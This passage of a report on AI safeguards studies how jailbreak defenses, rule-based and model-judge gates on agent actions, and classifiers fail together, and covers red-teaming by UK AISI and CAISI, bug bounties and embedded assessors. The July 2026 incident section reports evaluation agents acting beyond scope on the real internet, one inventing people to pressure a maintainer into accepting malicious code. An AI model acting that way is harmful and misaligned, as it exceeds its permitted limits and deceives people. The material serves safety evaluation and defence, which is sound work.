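The perturbation aggregator may even have made Llama-2 more vulnerable. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave both models identical prompts with and without the aggregator, it reduced successful attacks on Vicuna but not on Llama-2. Of the prompts written against the aggregator, 53% succeeded on Llama-2 with it and 42% without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The aggregator could plausibly have this effect if changing a few characters disrupts the model's refusal more than it disrupts the attack. The model would then comply with most of the altered copies, and the vote would select a harmful answer.

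Against the full stack on Llama-2, the fluent attack failed in all 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, but they don't claim the success rate is zero. Even if the attempts were independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate of about 1%. With no safeguard failures to correlate, the method can't show whether the layers would fail together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed leave open how to measure that for safeguards that work well.

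## Rules and model judges that screen an agent's actions

The attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2 tried to get the models to write harmful text, but an agent can also do harm directly, for example by running a command that deletes a company's database or publishes its passwords. Some developers therefore put gates between an agent and its tools to check each proposed action before it runs. One kind of gate compares the text of the action with a list of patterns. Another, called a judge, is a language model that reads the action and decides whether it should run.

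Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026) tests how often such gates miss the same dangerous action. Its results describe fixed collections of actions because, unlike in the study of seven safeguards, no attacker adapted to the gates. Somebody who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matches none of them.

### One set of rules and four judges

The 174 rules came from a program that Yang described in *AgentTrust* (2026), which intercepts agents' actions. Each rule is a pattern that the text of an action either matches or doesn't. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Every gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review.

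Yang used 1,119 actions in three sets. The rules had already been tuned on the first 300. The AgentTrust project wrote another 630 later, but it added a rule when one of these exposed a gap, so the rules had an advantage there too. The last 189 are an outside test set on subjects the rules do not target, such as cloud accounts, databases and software supply chains. The gates should block 560 of the actions, allow 379 and warn about the other 180.

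The table compares two pairs of gates on the 560 dangerous actions.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus 5 | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Multiplying the separate miss rates predicts almost exactly how many actions the rules and the judge both missed, but the number that both judges missed was nearly five times the number predicted this way.

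Both results are for gates that examine every action. AgentTrust itself sends only ambiguous cases to a judge, so the judge would never receive a dangerous action that the rules wrongly treated as clear.

### Counting layers by what they let through

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would let through as much as the pair does. If n independent layers each have a miss rate of g, they all miss the same action with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the joint miss rate and solving for n gives the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

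n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). For the rules and Opus 5, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. Their joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125, so n is −4.38 / −2.13, or about 2.06. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052. That makes n −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.32, so the second judge adds roughly a third of an independent layer.

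The lowest possible value of n depends on the two gates' miss rates. Two gates can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so n is at least ln(the lower miss rate) / ln(g). This floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as the gap between them grows. For the rules and Opus 5 it is 1.06, which is low enough for n to distinguish shared misses from independent ones. But Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. If this blocklist were paired with a judge that misses 10.5%, the pair would score 1.87 even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed, so a score close to 2 is hard to interpret without knowing the floor.

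Pairs made up of the rules and one judge came to between 1.80 and 2.13 layers, while pairs of judges came to between 1.21 and 1.57. The difference is clearest when all three sets are pooled. Each set alone has so few joint misses that most of the uncertainty intervals overlap.

Yang does not conclude that rules and judges fail independently, because finding no correlation may only mean that there are too few data. Yang therefore ran a separate test that could have supported independence. It uses the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules miss it with the odds when the rules catch it. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang decided beforehand to count a pair as independent if its ratio was reliably between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed, and three could not have passed even with an observed ratio of exactly 1. The interval for the rules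 and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10, which is compatible with a strong link between their misses.

A looser test, also fixed in advance, required only that the correlation be below 0.30. All four pairs passed it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, two judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang therefore discarded the test.

### When "ask a human" counts as a catch

A review verdict neither runs nor stops an action, so counting it as a catch, as the figures so far do, is right only if a person examines the action and decides correctly. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. It looked far better than any other judge because it let only 8 dangerous actions through outright, a miss rate of 1.4%. If the 47 reviews count as misses, its miss rate is 9.8%, about the same as Opus 5's 10.9%.

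Yang lists five conclusions as reversed by counting reviews as misses instead of catches, although some of the changes are matters of degree. GPT-5.5 no longer stood out as the best judge, and its misses no longer looked less correlated with the other judges' misses. The apparent benefit of pairing it with a judge from another company halved. GPT-5.5 had seemed to catch 21 dangerous actions that the three Anthropic judges let through, but 8 of those catches were only reviews. The rules and a judge now significantly beat two judges in all 12 comparisons, up from 6 when reviews counted as catches.

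How much a review is worth depends on the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Most prompts are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a controlled test with 1,053 paid participants, the company replaced a routine prompt with a dangerous command, and people caught it only 13.6% of the time. If reviewers did no better on GPT-5.5's 47 escalations, its miss rate would be about 8.7%. They might do better, since a judge would send them only the actions it found suspicious. (Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check.)

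Escalating more actions to a human reviewer can also make each review less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second gate tires the reviewer, and the study measured the highest safety at an escalation rate well below 100%. If a developer counts every reviewed action as caught, the gate's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports the number of reviews.

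### Better rules that added nothing

From here on, reviews count as misses. To measure what an extra gate adds, Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that the stack missed and the extra gate caught. Summed over the four stacks, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22, though the same action can count more than once. All four judges together missed 19 dangerous actions, and the rules caught 17 of those.

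Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the rules still caught the same 86 actions that the stacks of judges had missed. Nearly all of the improvement came on the outside test set, where all four judges had already caught every action that the pack newly blocked. A developer choosing by miss rate alone would never have considered the crude blocklist, which had a miss rate of 85.7%, yet it caught nine actions that had got past stacks of judges.

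The result concerns one pack and fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that adding rules is generally useless. The result also depends on the judges running. If a setting turned them off on some path, as happened to the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, only the pack's rules would stop those actions there. Overlap between gates can therefore limit the damage when one is off, even though it doesn't lower the joint miss rate measured with every gate on.

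A gate can also be independent and still not very useful. On the outside test set, the rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% on each of the other two sets. Even if those misses were unrelated to a judge's, the rules would let through about half of whatever the judge missed. Combining the rules with a judge beat combining two judges in all 12 comparisons on the 630-action set, but in only one of 12 on the outside set. The miss rate for unfamiliar actions could be higher than 52.9%, because the outside set leaves out 31 actions that a human annotator labelled differently from the language model that first labelled them.

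All three sets come from the AgentTrust project, so Yang also tested the gates on 558 risky command-line programs that another team had collected. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges, in fixed versions, missed between 60% and 73%. The rules' misses overlapped more with the judges' than before, about halfway between the floor and full independence. Pairs of judges stayed close to the floor.

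### A judge that was sometimes another model

Yang sent the actions to the judges in batches and requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. The transcript shows a refusal before 12 of these answers and a change of version for two more. The other 36 substitutions appear only in the field that names the model that served each call, which Yang logged every time. The Opus 5 figures above therefore combine results from two models.

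The substitutions were also uneven across the sets. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the outside set, half of those in the 630-action set and 32% of those in the set used for tuning. Comparing the judge's accuracy across the sets would therefore partly mean comparing two models. Yang had planned to analyse only the batches from whichever version answered most often, but that would have left 279 of the 560 dangerous actions, so Yang kept them all and also reported the two versions separately. The main result held, since neither version's misses correlated much with the rules' misses (0.05 for Opus 5 and −0.07 for Opus 4.8).

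Yang does not say why the model changed, but a feature of Anthropic's products could explain it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a conversation may switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags a cybersecurity request. This happens by default in the company's apps, including its coding agent, but programmers who call the model directly have to turn it on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Those replies are not marked as switched, because no model declined the requests, but their model field and usage record still identify the model that answered. The apps are supposed to show users a notice. The explanation fits because Yang collected the verdicts through a coding assistant and the material was full of dangerous commands, but nothing in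 the logs confirms it.

If it is correct, the problem goes beyond research. Judges have to read dangerous commands, which a provider's own classifiers are likely to divert to another model. A company could carefully test one judge and end up with another screening its riskiest actions. There may also be no verdict. In the test on another team's programs, a filter blocked every response from Haiku on four batches, 40 programs in total. A gate needs a rule for missing verdicts, and that rule should not let the action run.

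The model version can make a large difference. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Sonnet 4.6 let through 21 of the dangerous actions (counting reviews as catches), while Sonnet 5 had let through 95. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. But an older run, recorded as the same Sonnet 4.6, had raised only 6. Yang had presented the actions differently in that run, so even a fixed version doesn't guarantee a stable miss rate. The gap between rule–judge pairs and judge–judge pairs was much steadier and appeared in all three collections.

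Other testers have had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators of Claude Fable 5 had to search their logs for answers that came from Opus 4.8, because the coding agent recorded the switch separately from the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its release, found such switches in about 8% of tasks. On one set of graduate-level science questions, another evaluator scored Fable 5 at 93% when it included Opus 4.8's answers and 56% when it counted refusals as failures.

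*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research on language models, advises researchers to record the exact model version, because one product name can cover several. This takes little effort, and Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), now does part of it automatically. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect logs the model behind each reply, including when a request went straight to a substitute model without a refusal.

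### Judges from different companies

In Yang's test, using judges from different companies did very little to stop them from sharing mistakes. Pairs of Anthropic judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.32 layers. Pairs that combined a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with one of the other four were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers on the two of three sets where the DeepSeek judge was tested.

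Larger studies also find that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

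Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found correlated errors among much newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of strong judges and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. Adding five of these small models to six strong judges roughly doubled the amount of independent information. Yet a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models made many more mistakes. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset, where the strong judges were less accurate.

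Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the same trade-off with the formula for two layers in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained probes on 15 open-weight models to tell true claims from false ones. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing an accurate pair mattered far more than choosing models from different families.

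Some evidence suggests, however, that different models' errors can be only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while the other models it compared averaged 0.90 with each other. But it measured how far answers deviated from a standard, not whether two judges miss the same dangerous item. Claude and Gemini were also the only two models that did well, so the figure may not apply to a choice between equally good judges.

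### Why judges miss the same things

Judges may fail together partly because some cases are harder than others, as with the jailbreak safeguards on Vicuna. To estimate how much of the judges' excess joint misses this explains, Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other gates got it wrong. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on whether those other gates included the rules and on how Yang counted reviews. Yang concludes that the data can't determine the share.

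Yang also tested whether disguised commands were a weakness the judges shared. Disguised actions got past two judges at once less often than other actions of similar difficulty. This is evidence against disguise as the main cause of joint misses, but the test included very few of them.

Other studies attribute much less to difficulty. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 14% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the small models' errors, and on their main dataset it explained none of the correlation among the strong judges.

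These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure difficulty differently. Yang's study compares each model with other models, so an item that confuses every language model but no human counts as difficult, while Kohli's compares models with people and would count the same item as a shared weakness. Neither comparison shows where the weakness comes from. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by giving three small models further training on preferences between answers. The models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this kind of training alone probably isn't the cause.

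### From pairs to larger stacks

Kohli expresses the loss of independence as a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges at the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. The number of effective votes measures how much information a vote contains, so it differs from Yang's number of layers, which concerns how often every judge misses.

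Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, and *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that many combinations of judges did worse than their best member at detecting attacks. Weak judges can outvote a strong one when they pool their verdicts, but not when any gate can block on its own.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that measuring how often each pair of gates fails together is still not enough to predict how often a larger stack fails. Suppose three gates each miss half of all dangerous actions, and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as independence predicts. If the actions fall into four equal groups, one group might get past all three gates while each of the others gets past a different single gate. Or three groups might each get past a different pair of gates, while all three gates catch the fourth. The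 miss rates for single gates and pairs are the same in both cases, but the stack lets through 25% of the actions in the first and none in the second.

Estimates based on pairwise correlations seem to understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems the comparison is imprecise, and Chen puts the actual rate at 1.7 to 3.4 times the predicted one.

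Yang's full stack had even fewer misses. Only two of the 560 dangerous actions got past the rules and all four judges, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

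## What outside testers found, and the risks of testing with safeguards off

Yang assembled the agent gates to study them, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with their seven safeguards. In 2025 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using or preparing to release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. They found several ways to get harmful requests past classifiers. UK AISI also found faults in OpenAI's products that improving the classifiers would not have fixed.

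### Faults outside the classifiers

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biology. It also let them read its monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off some safeguards so the testers could examine others separately. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI shared non-public tools and details of its safeguards.

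UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by training its classifiers further. Others revealed faults in product configuration that let malicious content in or out "without triggering moderation", and others led OpenAI to fix how it had implemented policy enforcement. OpenAI gives no example of an enforcement fault, but enforcement happens after a safeguard has recognised a violation, so a classifier could presumably have identified a violation correctly and still had no effect.

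OpenAI doesn't break the reports down by type, so outsiders can't tell how common the configuration faults were. It credits end-to-end testing, in which people use the whole product as a customer would, with exposing these faults. Testers who fed text straight into the classifier would have bypassed the faulty settings and measured the same miss rate before and after the repair.

By the end of the work, UK AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many moderation flags. UK AISI concluded that a real attacker would probably be flagged and eventually banned while still developing the attack. This argument is sensible for people who have to experiment against a working classifier, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the tests, so the testers did not observe the bans that the conclusion relies on. The argument also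 doesn't cover a configuration fault, because someone who finds one may not set off any flags.

Testers can easily overestimate a layer of protection, as CAISI's team did with ChatGPT Agent. The team found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought other protections in the product made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined the vulnerabilities with a way of hijacking the agent and got past those protections about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

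Both bodies tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access much like that at OpenAI. The testers had models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on the design of the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores in real time. In all five examples Anthropic gives of their findings, a classifier misjudged text, for instance because the text contained hidden instructions or disguised a harmful request. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and redesigned its safeguards in response to one, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it.

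None of Anthropic's five examples is a routing or configuration fault, but when the company published them on 12 September 2025, its contractor platforms had lacked working biological classifiers for about four months. The testers had better access to the classifiers than almost anyone else outside the company, but they could not learn from that access where else the classifiers were supposed to run. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog written without inside information, had called some companies' safeguards "adequate if enabled" but said it was unclear whether they were always in place.

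### What a bug bounty leaves out

A bug bounty's terms determine what it can show. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in April 2026, offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions. The prompt had to work in a new conversation without setting off moderation. The program covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding agent.

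The earlier programmes were similarly narrow. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT Agent, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only GPT-5. Each had ten questions.

Suppose that nobody had won the GPT-5.5 reward. That would be some evidence that the safeguards in Codex Desktop resist this kind of attack, depending on how many skilled people tried and for how long. It would say little about requests that differ in any of these ways:

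| | What the bounty tested | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Codex Desktop | ChatGPT, direct access for programmers and other products |
| Conversation | One prompt in a new chat | Requests that build up over many turns |
| Goal | One prompt that works for all five questions | A different prompt for each question |
| Account | Accounts that accepted applicants used | Customers, staff or testers with exemptions |
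| Subject | Biology | Cyberattacks and other kinds of harm |

The choice of which products and account types to test matters most for finding coverage gaps. If a setting had turned off the biology classifier for some customers who call GPT-5.5 from their own programs, testing in Codex Desktop could not have revealed it. A researcher who found the gap elsewhere by chance could have reported it through one of OpenAI's other bounties, but the biology programme gave nobody a reason to look for it.

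The narrow scope is useful because a fixed set of questions gives the reward a condition that people can check. A universal jailbreak is also a reasonable target if, as the companies believe, serious misuse requires many answers. But the result does not show how well OpenAI's biological safeguards work in general.

The result also goes out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. It ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their findings, so a lack of published jailbreaks doesn't show that nobody found one.

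### Why evaluators get models with fewer safeguards

Some tests don't work with the safeguards that customers get. An evaluator learns little about whether a model can break into a network if the model refuses to try. Companies therefore give trusted evaluators versions that refuse less, or turn off the classifiers around the model. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and another that it calls "railfree".

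Such access is an exempt path, much like the exemptions that companies give to vetted customers. Unlike with the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, someone grants this access on purpose and knows who has it. But the usual safeguards are still missing, and the user is often an agent that works for hours without a person approving each step.

Cybersecurity tests add to the risk. Anthropic points out that they reward a model for persistence and for finding ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something dangerous in each run, the chance of it happening at least once in 5,000 independent runs would be about 99%.

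### The incidents of July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise that the institute carried out with seven models. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

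In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being careful rather than on a technical barrier.

Two other disclosures came at about the same time. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had meant to keep an exercise off the internet but misconfigured the environment. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models also reached real systems because of a mistake in a third party's test environment.

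| Tests | Off by design | Missing or misconfigured | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber classifiers; isolation from the internet | Live monitoring, limits on internet use and instructions about it; some task prompts | A security alert about unusual data transfers |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | Some safeguards | Isolation from the internet | Irregular told OpenAI |
| Third-party tests, with Anthropic models | Cyber safeguards | Isolation from the internet; live monitoring | Anthropic investigated after a disclosure by OpenAI |

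Turning off the classifiers was a reasonable choice in each case, but it meant relying more on other protections, few of which were in place. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its efforts to monitor agents within the company had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

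According to the incident report, UK AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations but had not applied them to this exercise. It had given agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had accepted the risk with earlier models. It did not reconsider that decision soon enough as the models improved.

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, one protection may even have contributed to the harm after another failed. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but the faulty configuration had made this false. Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted signs of a real network in a way that fit their belief that it was simulated. It now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of a statement about what the model can reach, because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails. This change can't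 solve the whole problem, because the models were also willing to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow goal, which Anthropic describes as a separate alignment failure.

The failure rates in the UK runs are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unauthorised action, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs used separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), but all of them had access to the same internet, where one agent left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol likewise used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

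The alert at UK AISI came from general security monitoring that was not designed for the evaluation. It detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, this alert might never have come. On 3 August, six days after the alert, UK AISI told OpenAI about the two actions by its model. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off for these runs.

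### New rules for testing

All three organisations responded within weeks. UK AISI is adding internet access controls to the affected exercises, and monitoring that can block actions during an evaluation. Staff will have to justify internet access each time, and the institute is searching earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. OpenAI promised to review how it approves reduced safeguards and internet access, and how quickly testers must report an incident, but it did not describe any changes already made.

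Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers should run the model in a sandbox with no internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision. They should also check beforehand that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for routes outside it. A monitor given the scope of the exercise should end any run that goes beyond it.

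For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of monitor restores some of the protection lost by turning safeguards off, without interfering with the test. An ordinary cyber classifier would block an attack on the simulated network, which is what the evaluator wants to study. A monitor that checks the target of an action can allow that attack but stop the same attack on a real company.

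Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found several previously unnoticed sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It then extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use.

The rules do not yet cover all the exempt traffic. They apply to organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. When Anthropic announced them on 31 August, it was still writing companion rules for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. A partner's agent could go beyond its task in the same way, even if nobody calls the work an evaluation.

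### Assessors inside the companies

Outside testing also depends on whether a company is willing to give access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Later testing can still find weaknesses, but by then the safeguards are already in use.

In the autumn, both companies began letting some assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some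 redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access at "employee level", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but says that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

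The published terms of three of the arrangements are detailed enough to compare. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines one arrangement, and Mowshowitz quotes the rest of its conditions.

| Assessor | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information; METR may disclose that it did |
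| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions and allows no results on internal-only models |

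Outside evaluators have often had worse terms than these. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that assessors had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though they were free to give their main conclusions about risk. Readers know this only because METR had the right to tell them. A temporary redaction would be easier to defend for a coverage gap, since a description of an open gap is useful to an attacker. Once the company has closed the gap, that reason for redacting mostly disappears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should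 test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

An embedded assessor with employee-like access might have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms by asking for the number of flags on each platform and noticing that these had none. An outside tester without a contractor's account had almost no chance of finding it. A tester with an account might have noticed that nothing was ever blocked, but could not have discovered the missing logs, because an answer looks the same whether or not the company records it.

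Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment, and that testers can't examine those procedures by testing the finished model. There is some evidence that giving outside testers access inside a company works. A METR staff member who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for agents found several new vulnerabilities.

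Access alone is not enough, though, since Anthropic's employees had at least as much of it for eleven months and did not notice the gap. An assessor has time set aside to look for such faults and fewer reasons to assume that the system works as its designers intended. That helps only if checking coverage is part of the assessment. METR's first published assessment under the new arrangement at Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The OpenAI pilots concentrate on misaligned behaviour during training and internal use, and their announced questions do not include whether the biology classifiers run for every customer.

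Two of the planned assessments come closer. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. To safely conclude that they haven't, it needs to know which internal uses OpenAI monitors.

The narrower terms at OpenAI would make a missing log especially hard to report. Transluce has to request any further access, and it can't request records from a platform it doesn't know about. Apollo might hear of an unmonitored platform from an employee, but it may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which could be difficult if the platform kept no records. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

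## Published ways to map coverage and test for joint gaps

To check coverage, an assessor needs to know where each safeguard should run and needs evidence that it ran there. Developers can provide both using existing methods from guidance on AI safeguards and from ordinary software engineering.

### A list of every path

An inventory lists every way to reach the model, including each product, programming interface, account type, contractor tool and exemption, along with the safeguards that must run on each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process for developers, and the first two steps produce part of this inventory. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that limit what people can get from the system,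 control who gets access, and keep the protection effective over time. In the remaining steps, the developer gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is sufficient.

Writing down assumptions could have helped Anthropic with its contractor platforms, since somebody could have checked an assumption like "Our vendors' screening would keep out an attacker." But the Institute's example requirement is that safeguards must keep "users" from carrying out cyberattacks, and a developer could easily take "users" to mean only customers.

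A list of safeguards is also easier to write than a list of paths. Anthropic's *Risk Report* arranges its protections by type, under headings such as real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and the bug bounty. A document arranged this way can describe every classifier accurately without mentioning a platform where none of them runs. A table of the same information arranged by path would show an empty row for that platform. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers evaluate safeguards across "different deployment contexts", but its report on safeguards doesn't include a path-by-path inventory or explain how to make one.

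The Forum mentions System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for hazards that arise when parts that each work correctly interact. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, helped develop it. Analysts draw a diagram of which parts control which, then ask what would happen if each control action came too late, came at the wrong time or never came. An analyst could use this method to ask what happens when a classifier doesn't run, but only for the paths in the diagram. The Forum says the method is not yet common practice for AI safeguards.

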